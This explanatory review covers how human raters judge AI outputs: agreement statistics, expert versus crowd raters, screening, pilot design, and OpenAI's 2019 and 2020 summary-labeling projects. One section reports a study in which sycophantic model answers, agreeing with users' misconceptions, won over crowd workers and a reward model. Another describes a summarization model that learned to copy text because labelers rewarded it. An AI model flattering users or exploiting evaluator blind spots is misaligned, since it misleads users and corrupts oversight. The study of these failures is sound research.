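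Several of the results on agreement in this section come from *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which compiles earlier studies, including results for the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, in which experts answer yes/no questions about a story's craft. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) reports scores by three raters for 100 pieces of writing. *HAMLET* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents perform drama and reports agreement on ratings of their performances.

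| Judgment | Source | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better story overall | Motwani and colleagues | Kappa | 0.55 |
| Better research report overall | Lv and colleagues | Kappa | 0.43 |
| Story structure, pacing | Spangher and colleagues (expert tests) | Kappa | 0.39 |
| Character | Spangher and colleagues (expert tests) | Kappa | 0.31 |
| Coherence, exposition | Spangher and colleagues (expert tests) | Kappa | 0.27 |
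| Funniness | Spangher and colleagues (crowd ratings) | Alpha | 0.12 |
| Craft | *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery* | Alpha | 0.23 |
| Structure and coherence | *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery* | Alpha | 0.20 |
| Characterization | *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery* | Alpha | 0.08 |
| Originality | *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery* | Alpha | 0.04 |
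| Character performance | *HAMLET* | Alpha | 0.75 |
| Narrative quality | *HAMLET* | Alpha | 0.72 |

*CLIN* (2026) also found low agreement on originality when five annotators scored short Persian literary texts. The reliability of their average score was 0.395 for originality and 0.557 for elaboration, where 1 means that all the variation comes from the texts rather than the annotators. A single annotator's scores are much less reliable than the average of five. If R is the reliability of the average, the standard conversion to a single annotator is R/(5 − 4R), which gives about 0.12 for originality and 0.20 for elaboration.

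The agreement figures for overall preferences come from comparisons of two texts, while most of those for separate qualities come from judgments of one text at a time. They therefore do not show that overall preferences are more reliable. The experts who judged Chinese paintings agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them, so the format may explain part of the gap. The best test would be to ask the same people about both overall preference and separate qualities for the same pairs. Motwani and colleagues did this, asking for an overall choice and six judgments on matters such as plot and creativity, but they report agreement only for the overall choice.

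Agreement can vary widely between projects even when raters judge the same quality. Alpha was 0.08 for characterization in one project and 0.75 for character performance in another. One possible reason is that some sets of texts vary more in how good they are. Raters who typically differ by a point will have a high alpha if the texts range from terrible to excellent, because the differences between texts are much larger than the differences between raters. If all the texts deserve about a 3, the same one-point differences will bring alpha close to 0. The raters with an alpha of 0.08 differed by 1.06 points on average.

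Alpha can also be low when raters partly agree about which texts are better. An alpha of 0.04 suggests that the three raters barely agreed on originality. If so, their average score would be mostly noise, and no other score should correlate with it above about 0.3. Yet an automated score had a correlation of 0.44 with the average. This may be due to chance, since the 95% interval starts at 0.27, or some raters may have been stricter than others. Differences in strictness lower alpha but do not change the order of the averages when the same people rate every text.

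Raters agree much more about what a text contains than about how good it is. Spangher and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.72 for identifying whom a dark-humor meme targets, an alpha of 0.82 for recognizing parody in television scenes, and a kappa of 0.88 for noticing when a forum poster reveals something personal.

The compilation covers 65 concepts that language models had trouble conveying to one another. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of them, and people agreed at least moderately on 76% of those. Many of the 65 concepts concern identity or social groups, so the 76% does not estimate agreement on qualities of writing in general.

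The names of some qualities are also vague. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people judge literary style, coders read judges' written explanations and marked which criteria each one mentioned. Kappa was 0.71 for mentions of formal constraints, but 0.34 for voice and 0.27 for novelty. Raw agreement on voice and novelty was 71 to 74%, and according to the study, kappa is low partly because few explanations mentioned them. Still, if readers cannot easily agree on whether a comment is about novelty, raters scoring novelty may well have different things in mind.

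### Poor measurement or different tastes

Raters may disagree about writing because they apply a shared standard unreliably, as when they skim, tire or misread the question. Or they may read carefully and like different things. Lv and colleagues favor something close to the second explanation, attributing most of their best model's remaining errors to pairs that are genuinely ambiguous. But either cause can produce a split vote, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

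**Repeat judgments.** Comparing how often raters repeat their own choices with how often they agree with each other helps show whether they disagree because of mistakes or different tastes. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs. If they share a standard but make independent mistakes, each gives the answer that fits the standard about 82% of the time, and a rater who judges the same pairs again will repeat only about 70% of their own choices. If they instead have firm but different tastes, each will repeat nearly all of their own choices while still agreeing with the other on 70% of pairs.

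The second round should come long enough after the first for raters to forget their answers. Even then, high self-agreement does not prove that raters differ in taste, because a rater can misread a question the same way both times.

Neither Lv and colleagues nor Motwani and colleagues report repeat judgments by the same rater. The closest evidence comes from the students who judged chatbot responses in two formats. They agreed with themselves hardly more often than with each other. This suggests that their disagreements came more from unreliable judgments than from stable differences in taste, although the change of format may have contributed.

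Discussion should settle a disagreement when one rater missed something, such as a contradiction in the plot. It is less likely to help when both raters noticed that a story ends without resolving anything and only one of them likes that. Discussion seems to have settled most of the researchers' disagreements about Reddit summaries, so probably few of those were firm differences in taste. There is no similar evidence for the story or report comparisons.

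Raters may also defer to a more confident colleague. A better test would have raters vote privately after the discussion and then judge new pairs separately. If agreement also rises on the new pairs, the discussion probably cleared up a misunderstanding about the standard.

Written reasons can provide some of the same evidence without a meeting. Lv and colleagues required raters to explain each choice in one to three sentences and used the explanations for auditing. An analyst could check whether raters who voted differently disagree about what a report contains, or describe it the same way but value different things.

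If raters disagree because their tastes differ, each rater's choices should follow a pattern. A reader who likes plain prose should consistently choose the plainer story, so an analyst could learn this preference from half of the reader's choices and use it to predict the other half. Random mistakes would not be predictable in this way.

The story comparisons hint that the annotators differed in some lasting way. All three agreed on 70.8% of pairs, and the two who agreed most often did so on 84.8%. The third annotator was therefore alone in disagreeing on 14% of pairs, or about 70 stories out of 500. By the same calculation, the annotator outside the pair that agreed least often was alone on only 6%, or about 30. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the annotators were interchangeable.

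The annotator who was alone more often may have had unusual taste or may just have been less careful. Looking at that annotator's choices in the 70 pairs could help show which. If most of them favored the less ornate story, for example, taste would be the better explanation. Carelessness or fatigue would be more likely if the choices had nothing in common and came mostly at the end of long sessions.

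## Choosing between experts, trained contractors and crowd workers

A project can more easily tell carelessness from unusual taste if it decided beforehand whose judgment it wanted. Crowd workers sign up through an open platform and get little training or contact with the researchers. Trained contractors pass a screening for one project and then get instructions and feedback. Experts have professional knowledge of the subject or craft they judge. The choice among them depends mainly on what a rater needs to make the judgment.

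| The judgment requires | Example | Likely raters |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | Does the summary leave out the main problem in the post? | Trained contractors |
| Subject knowledge | Is this explanation of a tax rule correct? | Experts in that subject |
| Craft | Which draft needs less work from an editor? | Professional writers or editors |
| Ordinary taste | Which story would you rather keep reading? | Crowd workers who resemble the audience |

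Many comparisons need more than one kind of rater. When raters compare two articles about a new drug, spotting a wrong dose takes subject knowledge, but any patient can say which article is easier to follow. A project can ask a pharmacist about the dose and patients about the clarity.

The word "expert" is not very informative by itself, because in the studies below it covers published writers, people with graduate degrees and university students. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) raises the question of who counts as an expert. It also cites a review in which only 7 of 71 papers on human evaluation of summaries described their quality control, so readers often can't tell how carefully researchers chose the raters.

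### Expert and crowd scores for summaries

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had five crowd workers and three experts score the same summaries, which 16 models had written for 100 news articles. Each rater scored coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The crowd workers had each completed at least 10,000 approved tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with an approval rate of 97% or more. The experts had written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in a senior thesis.

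The researchers found a correlation close to 0 between the crowd workers' average scores and the experts' average scores, so knowing how the crowd workers rated a summary did not help predict how the experts rated it.

Agreement within each group would not have revealed this problem. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts in their first round, so a project that chose the group with the higher agreement would have hired the crowd workers. Random errors are also a poor explanation for the missing correlation, because if alpha is 0.49 for single scores, an average of five should have a reliability of about 0.83. The crowd workers seem to have agreed about something the experts were not judging, though it isn't clear what. They gave each summary similar scores for all four qualities, perhaps because their general impression of it influenced every score.

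In the examples that Fabbri and colleagues print, the experts' scores are easier to defend. One summary, about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, ends a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency with the article. The crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, so they seem to have lowered its consistency score because of its poor wording. But the researchers picked these examples to illustrate the difference, so the examples don't show how often the crowd workers were wrong.

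A 2010 study by Gillick and Liu, which Fabbri and colleagues cite, had already found that non-experts' judgments of summaries can differ greatly from experts'. Both studies have influenced later projects. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), a study of product-review summaries, cites them for its decision to hire three raters with experience in the field instead of crowd workers.

The experts' alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round, in which they rechecked scores that differed from a colleague's by more than 2 points. They could see one another's first scores, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss contested cases. The 0.71 therefore measures agreement after discussion, as does the Reddit researchers' 95%. Gooding and Mansoor cite a later study by Iskender and others, which concluded that experts need meetings to judge summaries reliably.

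*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reanalyzed the relevance scores and found that experts agreed far more than crowd workers about which models wrote better summaries. This seems inconsistent with the first-round alphas, probably because the reanalysis used the experts' revised scores. It also compared models rather than single summaries, and averaging over many articles removes much of the noise in each person's scores.

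These results are evidence against using untrained crowd workers, but not against using non-experts in general. The trained contractors on the Reddit project agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Labelers can notice a word repeated three times in a row without being summarization researchers, as long as they have enough time to read carefully and a clear idea of what "fluency" covers.

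### Experts and crowd workers on the same pairs

MultiPref, a 2024 dataset of chatbot responses, is closer to the usual preference task, because two experts and two crowd workers compared each of its 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models, reports that the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field and that about 26% of all judgments were ties.

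*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs. If they used ties about as often as everyone else, chance agreement would be a little over a third and kappa about 0.2. The crowd workers probably did no better, since they agreed on only about 55% of the pairs on which the experts agreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.27 for all the annotators together.

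To compare the groups, Jha selected the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The groups gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other chose a winner.

The 9.2% is close to what we would expect if the groups were identical, though Jha treats it as evidence that the choice of annotators matters a good deal for individual labels. Suppose all four people come from one population, and each has an 80% chance of choosing the better response. Two people both choose it 64% of the time and both choose the other response 4% of the time. When both pairs of people are unanimous, they will still choose opposite winners in about 11% of cases (2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68²). Jha's other comparison, which included no crowd workers, gives a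 similar figure. The researchers who built MT-Bench, a chatbot test, and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 such cases.

Some evidence suggests that the groups differ. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the pairs, and each matched the crowd majority more often than the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. The models may share the crowd's preferences. The gap could also arise if the experts' labels were noisier or if the experts used ties differently, and Jha leaves the cause open.

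The difference between expert and crowd labels matters less when the goal is only to rank a few models. Both put MultiPref's six models in the same order, but Jha estimates that with ten evenly spaced models, switching groups would change the rank of at least one 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so the choice of group may still affect its training even when the ranking of six models is stable.

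Other recent projects report higher agreement between experts, but they also took more steps to produce it. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark covering text, images and other media, reports an alpha of 0.70 for a small group of PhD students. Each comparison came with a written criterion, and the researchers removed 15% of samples because the students could not reach a consensus. For *EditScore* (2025), which concerns image editing, two specialists in generative AI discussed each sample, and their ranking matched the full expert panel's majority vote more than 97% of the time. A relevant degree alone does not seem to give people a common standard for comparing two outputs.

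### Craft and ordinary taste in writing

Writing experts may also want something different from other readers. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, looked for such a difference in two existing preference datasets. They first had 26 professional writers read short passages of fiction and mark expressions that were novel or did not fit their context. One that did not fit was a blessing spoken "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

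They then gave GPT-5 some of the writers' examples and had it count both kinds of expression in texts that other people had already compared. The expert preferences came from three writers who compared pairs of imitations of famous authors, one by a trained writer and one by a language model. The crowd preferences came from LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means people tended to prefer the text with more of these expressions.

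| | Expert writers | Crowd voters |
|---|---|---|
| Novel expressions | 1.88 (p = 0.014) | 1.24 (p = 0.054) |
| Expressions that do not fit | 0.95 (p = 0.83) | 0.77 (p = 0.020) |

Experts and crowd voters both tended to prefer more novel texts, although the crowd result is marginal. Only the crowd voters clearly preferred texts with fewer ill-fitting expressions. Saakyan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two groups identify such expressions differently.

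The crowd chose against text that a professional writer would presumably also want to fix, so it would be odd to call this a crowd error. The experts may forgive a strange phrase in an otherwise original passage, or GPT-5 may have flagged phrases that a writer made strange on purpose. If the difference is real, a publisher of experimental fiction and the developer of a general writing assistant could reasonably choose different raters.

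However, the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. Their estimates for ill-fitting expressions differ by 0.21 on the log-odds scale, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.26 for that difference. GPT-5 was also poor at finding ill-fitting expressions, scoring 13.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 41.3 for novel expressions. The groups also judged different texts, and we would need both to judge the same pairs to establish a difference.

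It is also unclear how well professional writers agree about these qualities. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for novelty, which corresponds to 89% raw agreement because their version of kappa fixes chance agreement at one half. But the writers marked only 7% of expressions as novel, and two people who each marked 7% at random would agree 87% of the time. The high kappa therefore mostly reflects agreement that ordinary expressions are not novel.

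### Pooling crowd votes

Collecting several crowd votes per item can cancel out individual mistakes, but the result converges on what most crowd workers think. If 60% of crowd workers share the experts' preference on a pair, the majority vote of five workers will match the experts 68% of the time, and that of a very large group nearly always will. If only 40% share it, the majority vote of five will match the experts 32% of the time, and that of a very large group almost never will.

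In *PO-EMO*, Haider, Eger and colleagues (2020) asked people which emotions, such as sadness, suspense or awe, they felt when reading lines of poetry. Their experts were university students of linguistics or literature, two of whom reached an average kappa of 0.70 on individual lines. Ten crowd workers also labeled each of 59 four-line stanzas from the English poems. Kappa between the workers' pooled answers and the experts' was 0.24.

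Agreement with the experts kept rising as the researchers added crowd workers, and they thought 20 or 30 workers might do better. For sadness, kappa rose from 0.47 with four workers to 0.65 with ten, but it was below 0.2 for suspense, nostalgia, uneasiness and vitality. The pooled answers of two groups of five workers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.32 at best, so some of the gap between experts and crowd is noise that more votes would remove.

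We can't tell from the study how much of the gap would remain if both groups had worked under the same conditions. The students labeled poems in batches, got feedback after each one, and could consult 48 finished poems when in doubt. Their kappa was between 0.3 and 0.5 in the early batches. The researchers also encouraged them, when unsure, to give the answer they thought their colleague would give. The crowd workers had no such training and saw each stanza without the rest of the poem. The students' kappa of 0.70 may therefore be due as much to training as to studying literature, and a crowd with the same preparation might have come closer to it.

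### Errors that raters cannot see

Voting helps little when most raters lack the knowledge to spot an error. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One response corrected the user and explained why. The other was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with the user despite the facts. To make the sycophantic response persuasive, the researchers sampled 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

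Five crowd workers compared each pair of responses, for 1,330 judgments in total. The researchers gave them minimal instructions and told them not to check facts elsewhere. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. One of the easiest was that sound can travel through a vacuum. The hardest included the claims that all cells have a nucleus and that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational.

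The crowd workers had already passed two rounds of screening. They were judging answers addressed to someone else, so they had no false belief of their own to defend and only had to decide which of two confident explanations to trust. The reward model for Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, had a similar weakness and preferred the sycophantic response for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

The experiment probably understates how well crowd workers would do in an ordinary project. The false responses were unusually persuasive, and a quick search would have exposed many of them. Sharma and colleagues also warn that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. A few of the hardest are at least debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease.

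A project can respond by letting raters look things up, giving them a note from someone who knows the subject, or hiring experts. Hiring experts is difficult for a general chatbot. The 266 misconceptions range over mathematics, nutrition, geology and celebrity deaths, and a geologist is no better qualified to judge most of them than an educated crowd worker. Experts need to get questions in their own field, which requires a larger pool of experts and a way to route each prompt to the right one.

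Asking the intended users instead is risky when accuracy matters. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which users rated sycophantic responses higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. Ordinary readers may be the right judges of style, but they would also reward sycophantic answers.

### Screening

A project that hires contractors or crowd workers can test them on something close to the real task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose labelers for InstructGPT, an early model that it trained to follow instructions. The candidates were contractors from the freelancing site Upwork or the data-labeling company Scale AI. The researchers considered four things:

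- **Flagging sensitive text.** They labeled a set of prompts and responses themselves, marking anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and measured how often each candidate agreed.
- **Ranking responses.** Candidates ranked several responses to a prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- **Writing responses.** Candidates answered sensitive prompts that needed some tact, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7.
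- **Knowledge of different groups.** Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and it wanted the team to cover a broad range.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement on flagging and on comparisons, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They made the final selection by judgment, partly because the question about cultural groups has no objective score.

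Applying a 75% cutoff strictly will misclassify some candidates by chance. On a test of 50 comparisons, a candidate who would agree with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run has about a one in five chance of reaching 75%, and a candidate whose long-run rate is 80% has about the same chance of falling short. It makes sense to give borderline candidates more questions, or to look at which comparisons they and the researchers disagreed on.

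Past approval on a platform is a much weaker test. The crowd workers in SummEval had excellent records, yet their scores were unrelated to the experts'. *UniSumEval* (2024), a later benchmark for summaries, set lower requirements for past work (1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 95%) but admitted only people who correctly answered all ten comprehension questions modeled on the real task.

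Screening labelers by their agreement with the researchers' choices selects people who already think like the researchers. This is useful when the researchers define the standard, and it reduces the training needed after hiring. But it would defeat the purpose of a project meant to find out what ordinary readers enjoy. Such a project should screen for whether people read the texts, for example with questions about the plot, and not for which texts they prefer.

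### Running a pilot

A project that is unsure whether it needs experts or crowd workers can ask both to label the same pairs. Each pair needs at least two experts and two crowd workers, who work alone, follow the same instructions and choose A or B, with no ties allowed. The analyst then calculates how often experts agree with experts, crowd workers with crowd workers, and experts with crowd workers.

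Suppose a share *e* of experts and a share *c* of crowd workers would choose A on some pair. By the same formula as for two raters of summaries, experts agree with each other on that pair at a rate of e² + (1 − e)², and crowd workers at a rate of c² + (1 − c)². The rate between the groups is

expert–crowd = ec + (1 − e)(1 − c)

Averaging the expert–expert and crowd–crowd agreement rates and subtracting the expert–crowd rate gives exactly (e − c)², the squared difference between the two groups' vote shares on a pair. Over a whole pilot, the gap is the average of these squared differences. A gap of 0 means the groups split the same way on every pair, however much people disagree within each group. A gap of 4 percentage points, or 0.04, means the vote shares typically differ by about 20 points. Jha could apply the same calculation to MultiPref, with ties as a third option.

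Here are some invented results and how to read them:

| Expert–expert | Crowd–crowd | Expert–crowd | Gap | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 74% | 73% | 1 point | The groups have much the same preferences | Hire crowd workers |
| 80% | 62% | 69% | 2 points | Crowd workers share the experts' standard but make more mistakes | Screen or train them, or collect more votes |
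| 78% | 78% | 60% | 18 points | Each group has its own standard | Find out why they differ |
| 58% | 74% | 58% | 8 points | Experts have no common standard, or crowd workers share a shortcut | Ask both groups for reasons |
| 56% | 56% | 56% | 0 points | The pairs are too close, or the question is unclear | Change the pairs or the question |

The 69% in the second row comes from assuming that crowd workers follow the experts' standard but add random mistakes. The kappa between the groups is then the square root of the product of the kappas within them. With kappas of 0.60 among experts and 0.24 among crowd workers, this gives 0.38, or agreement on 69% of pairs. A much lower rate would suggest that crowd workers also judge by a different standard.

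Crowd workers are the better choice in the first row because they usually cost less. Fabbri and colleagues paid crowd workers an average of $12 an hour, while Saakyan and colleagues paid professional writers about $100 for two to three hours. But with 200 pairs, each within-group rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance. The analyst should bootstrap the pairs to get an interval for the gap.

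It also helps to have some raters judge the same pairs again a few days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If crowd workers in a pilot are no more consistent with themselves than this, 65% agreement between them and the experts does not show that the two groups have different tastes.

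If the gap between experts and crowd workers is large, the analyst can show the crowd workers what the experts objected to in pairs where the two groups disagreed, such as a false claim alongside its source. If the crowd workers change their minds, the project needs experts or better tools for checking. If they accept the point but keep their preference, the project should hire the group that better resembles its intended readers. The analyst should also show the experts the crowd workers' reasons, because the experts may have overlooked something that matters to everyone else.

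## Training labelers to judge as the researchers do

After choosing its labelers, a project has to teach them what it means by "better". OpenAI tried this with summaries of Reddit posts in 2019 and again in 2020, and published agreement figures both times. The 2019 labelers rewarded a quality the researchers did not want, but the 2020 labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

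### How the 2019 labelers came to reward copying

Ziegler and colleagues gave their labelers short instructions and about 100 examples. Under these instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one included information that did not appear in the post. A sentence copied from the post can meet all these criteria.

After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Copying kept most of its summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each of several models, 26 from this model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model that was trained on human-written summaries and paraphrased more.

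But the labelers liked copying far more than the researchers did. They preferred the copying model's summaries to the post authors' own 96% of the time, and a post's first three sentences to its author's summary 97% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were not judging the kind of quality the model was supposed to learn. The researchers had never told labelers to penalize copying, and a labeler who mainly checks whether a sentence appears in the post can work quickly.

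Some of the preference for copying may have been reasonable. Stiennon and colleagues later found that their own labelers preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the reference summaries, and the researchers generally agreed with these choices when they checked them by hand. On Reddit posts, though, copying did poorly in their evaluations. The researchers had also removed very short human summaries from the dataset, so copied text was compared with stronger summaries than in 2019.

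### Signs of a shared criterion

The agreement rates suggest that the 2019 labelers were following their own criterion, not just being careless. Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on summaries and on a task in which labelers chose the happiest continuation of a book excerpt. Each query offered four options, so guessing would give 25% agreement. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Task | Labeler–labeler | Researcher–researcher | Researcher–labeler if labelers only made more mistakes | Researcher–labeler as measured |
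|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiest continuation | 38 ± 2% | 62 ± 5% | 47% | 44 ± 5% |
| Best Reddit summary | 46 ± 2% | 61 ± 5% | 52% | 38 ± 5% |

The measured figures come from the more reliable appendix table. The fourth column uses the same calculation as the pilot with experts and crowd workers. It assumes that labelers share the researchers' standard but make more random mistakes. For summaries, kappas of 0.28 among labelers and 0.48 among researchers give an expected kappa of 0.37 between the groups, or 52% agreement.

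If labelers differed from researchers only in making more mistakes, a labeler would agree with a researcher more often than with another labeler, because the researcher is less likely to make a mistake. The continuation task fits this pattern, since labelers agreed with researchers 44% of the time and with each other 38% of the time.

The pattern reverses for the summaries, where labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time but with researchers only 38% of the time. The difference is only about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference. But 38% is also 14 points, or about two and a half standard errors, below the rate that extra mistakes alone would produce. A criterion that labelers shared with each other but not with the researchers would explain this shortfall.

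The agreement figures do not show what the labelers' criterion was, because the researchers measured agreement on summaries from the initial model, which copied much less than the trained one. The case that the criterion was copying rests on the labelers' strong preference for copied text and on instructions that did nothing to discourage it. Agreement rates also do not show whose criterion is better, and the labelers' was wrong in the sense that the project had hired them to apply a different one.

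### How fast data collection hid the problem

Ziegler and colleagues collected most of their summary labels online, while the language model was still training. The system sent labelers the model's latest summaries, retrained the reward model on their choices, and continued training the language model on the new scores. It retrained the reward model 19 times per run and kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for labelers.

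This left little time to check the labels. Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, had to change its usual quality checks to return answers quickly. By the time it identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices might already have influenced the reward model. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended, and they measured the agreement rates in the table afterward.

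A faster check might still have missed the problem, because Scale AI mainly compared labelers with other labelers. It taught the task to a few trusted labelers and tested everyone else on queries where several of the trusted labelers agreed. If the trusted labelers favored copied text, a newcomer who did the same would pass. Scale AI also sometimes compared labels with a small number from the researchers.

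The final evaluation had the same weakness. Labelers from the same company compared the finished model with its rivals, so a model that had learned to satisfy their criterion would do well. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

They blamed online collection for making the data worse and planned to collect labels in batches instead. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of online collection, because they also trained models on labels collected entirely in advance, but gathered those labels through the same fast system.

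### The 2020 procedure

Stiennon and colleagues changed when they collected labels and how they worked with labelers. They sent out a large batch of comparisons, waited for the results, retrained their models on all the labels so far, and prepared another batch. This gave them time to look for problems before the labels affected a model.

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They also hired a few labelers to do the same task and discussed their disagreements with them. These discussions could expose gaps in a definition that had seemed clear. For example, two people may both want a summary to be "accurate" but find that only one of them minds a missing detail.

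The researchers then drafted instructions for a larger group of labelers. In these, they explained Reddit's jargon, worked through an example comparison, and named the six qualities to consider: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They also said that labelers would learn to weigh these qualities through practice and feedback. For a separate task, in which labelers scored individual summaries, they added answers to the first few labelers' questions to the instructions.

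New labelers completed paid training in which they worked through a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Without the reason, a labeler who learns that summary B was the right answer may conclude that it won because it was longer. Learning that summary A invented a fact helps the labeler judge other pairs too.

The project kept only labelers who reached a minimum level of agreement with the researchers and a minimum speed. A speed requirement can encourage shortcuts, but the project paid by the hour, not by the comparison, so labelers had less to gain from rushing.

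Labelers continued to receive feedback after training. They could ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers held office hours and occasionally arranged one-on-one video calls to discuss disagreements. They also showed labelers cases where their choices differed from those of other labelers.

The researchers occasionally judged some of the same comparisons as the labelers to see how often each labeler agreed with them. They kept good labelers throughout the project and dismissed those who performed worst.

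In both the 2019 and 2020 projects, the researchers gave labelers instructions and examples. In 2020, they also explained their own choices, communicated with labelers directly, and recorded how often each labeler agreed with them. They built their own labeling website, where every labeler had a profile, which made it easier to see who misunderstood the task.

The training set required thousands of labeler hours and a good deal of the researchers' time. The procedure became stricter as the project went on, so the earliest labels had less supervision than the latest.

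### What changed between 2019 and 2020

In the 2020 project's best-known result, labelers agreed with researchers on 77 ± 2% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73 ± 4%. The difference is within the margin of error, and 77% is the most favorable of several estimates. The researchers measured it on one small model's summaries because they had labeled more of those than any others. The estimates for the whole training set and the final evaluation are both 73 ± 3%.

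Labelers in 2019 chose among four summaries instead of two, so kappa is the fairer comparison between the projects.

| Raters | 2019 agreement | 2019 kappa | 2020 agreement | 2020 kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher–labeler | 38 ± 5% | 0.17 | 77 ± 2% | 0.54 |
| Researcher–researcher | 61 ± 5% | 0.48 | 73 ± 4% | 0.46 |

Kappa between researchers and labelers roughly tripled from 2019 to 2020, while kappa between researchers barely changed. With the 73% estimate for the 2020 training set, researcher–labeler kappa is 0.46, still far above the 2019 figure.

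The researchers' agreement with each other is a control. Kappa doesn't fully correct for the easier choice in 2020, but an easier task should also have raised agreement between researchers, and it did not. The same reasoning applies if the 2020 summaries were closer in quality, or if leaving out comparisons with ties removed some of the hardest ones. These changes could affect researchers and labelers somewhat differently, but they are unlikely to explain such a large improvement in only one row.

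Still, the comparison is only suggestive. The two projects used different labelers, instructions and models, and the 2019 figures come from only 100 queries per task, labeled by two researchers. OpenAI also changed many parts of the procedure at once, so we can't tell whether the explanations, the chat room or the slower schedule mattered most.

It is also unclear how much the labelers learned. A project that keeps people who agree with the researchers will raise its average agreement rate even if nobody improves. For example, if candidates' long-run rates are spread evenly between 60% and 80%, keeping the better half raises the average from 70% to 75%. To measure learning, a project would have to follow the same labelers over time and test them on new pairs of similar difficulty.

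The 2020 models also beat human-written summaries less often than the 2019 model had. A 1.3-billion-parameter model, somewhat larger than the 2019 one, won 61% of the time, compared with 96% for the earlier model. Stronger human summaries probably explain part of the drop. But the 2019 result was not good evidence of quality, because a model can win almost every comparison when its judges reward an easy trick.

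### How later projects taught the criterion

Nakano and colleagues used a similar approach for WebGPT, a question-answering project. They gave labelers a video and detailed instructions, then checked the labelers' work by hand during a paid trial of a few hours. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons that every labeler was required to do. Researchers and labelers agreed 74% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

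The researchers also made judgments easier to make consistently by asking labelers whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, rather than whether it was true. Deciding whether a claim is true can take a lot of research, and two people may find different evidence. Labelers then compared the answers on points such as coherence and unsupported information before making an overall choice. The full procedure took about ten minutes per comparison, though most of its steps were optional 90% of the time.

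Nakano and colleagues also surveyed their labelers and asked whether they had found shortcuts for working faster. This question could have helped the 2019 project, because a labeler who looks for copied sentences may see it as a sensible way to check accuracy and have no reason to hide it.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset for training chatbots to be helpful without causing harm. About 70 full-time labelers judged answers to provocative or dangerous questions. AIJet Data, a data-labeling company, selected them from about 200 candidates with a test that required them to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time.

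Even so, the researchers rejected every batch for the first two weeks, and the company urgently requested meetings. Labelers had to decide whether an answer was safe and rank it against other answers in a single step. They and the researchers disagreed about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like, whether a factual error made an answer harmful, and how a chatbot should discuss topics such as gun control.

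The researchers then split the task into two stages. Labelers first checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and animal abuse, and marked it safe only if none applied. They then ranked the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues credit the two-stage design with an increase of about 15%. If they mean percentage points, that is a little over half of the rise.

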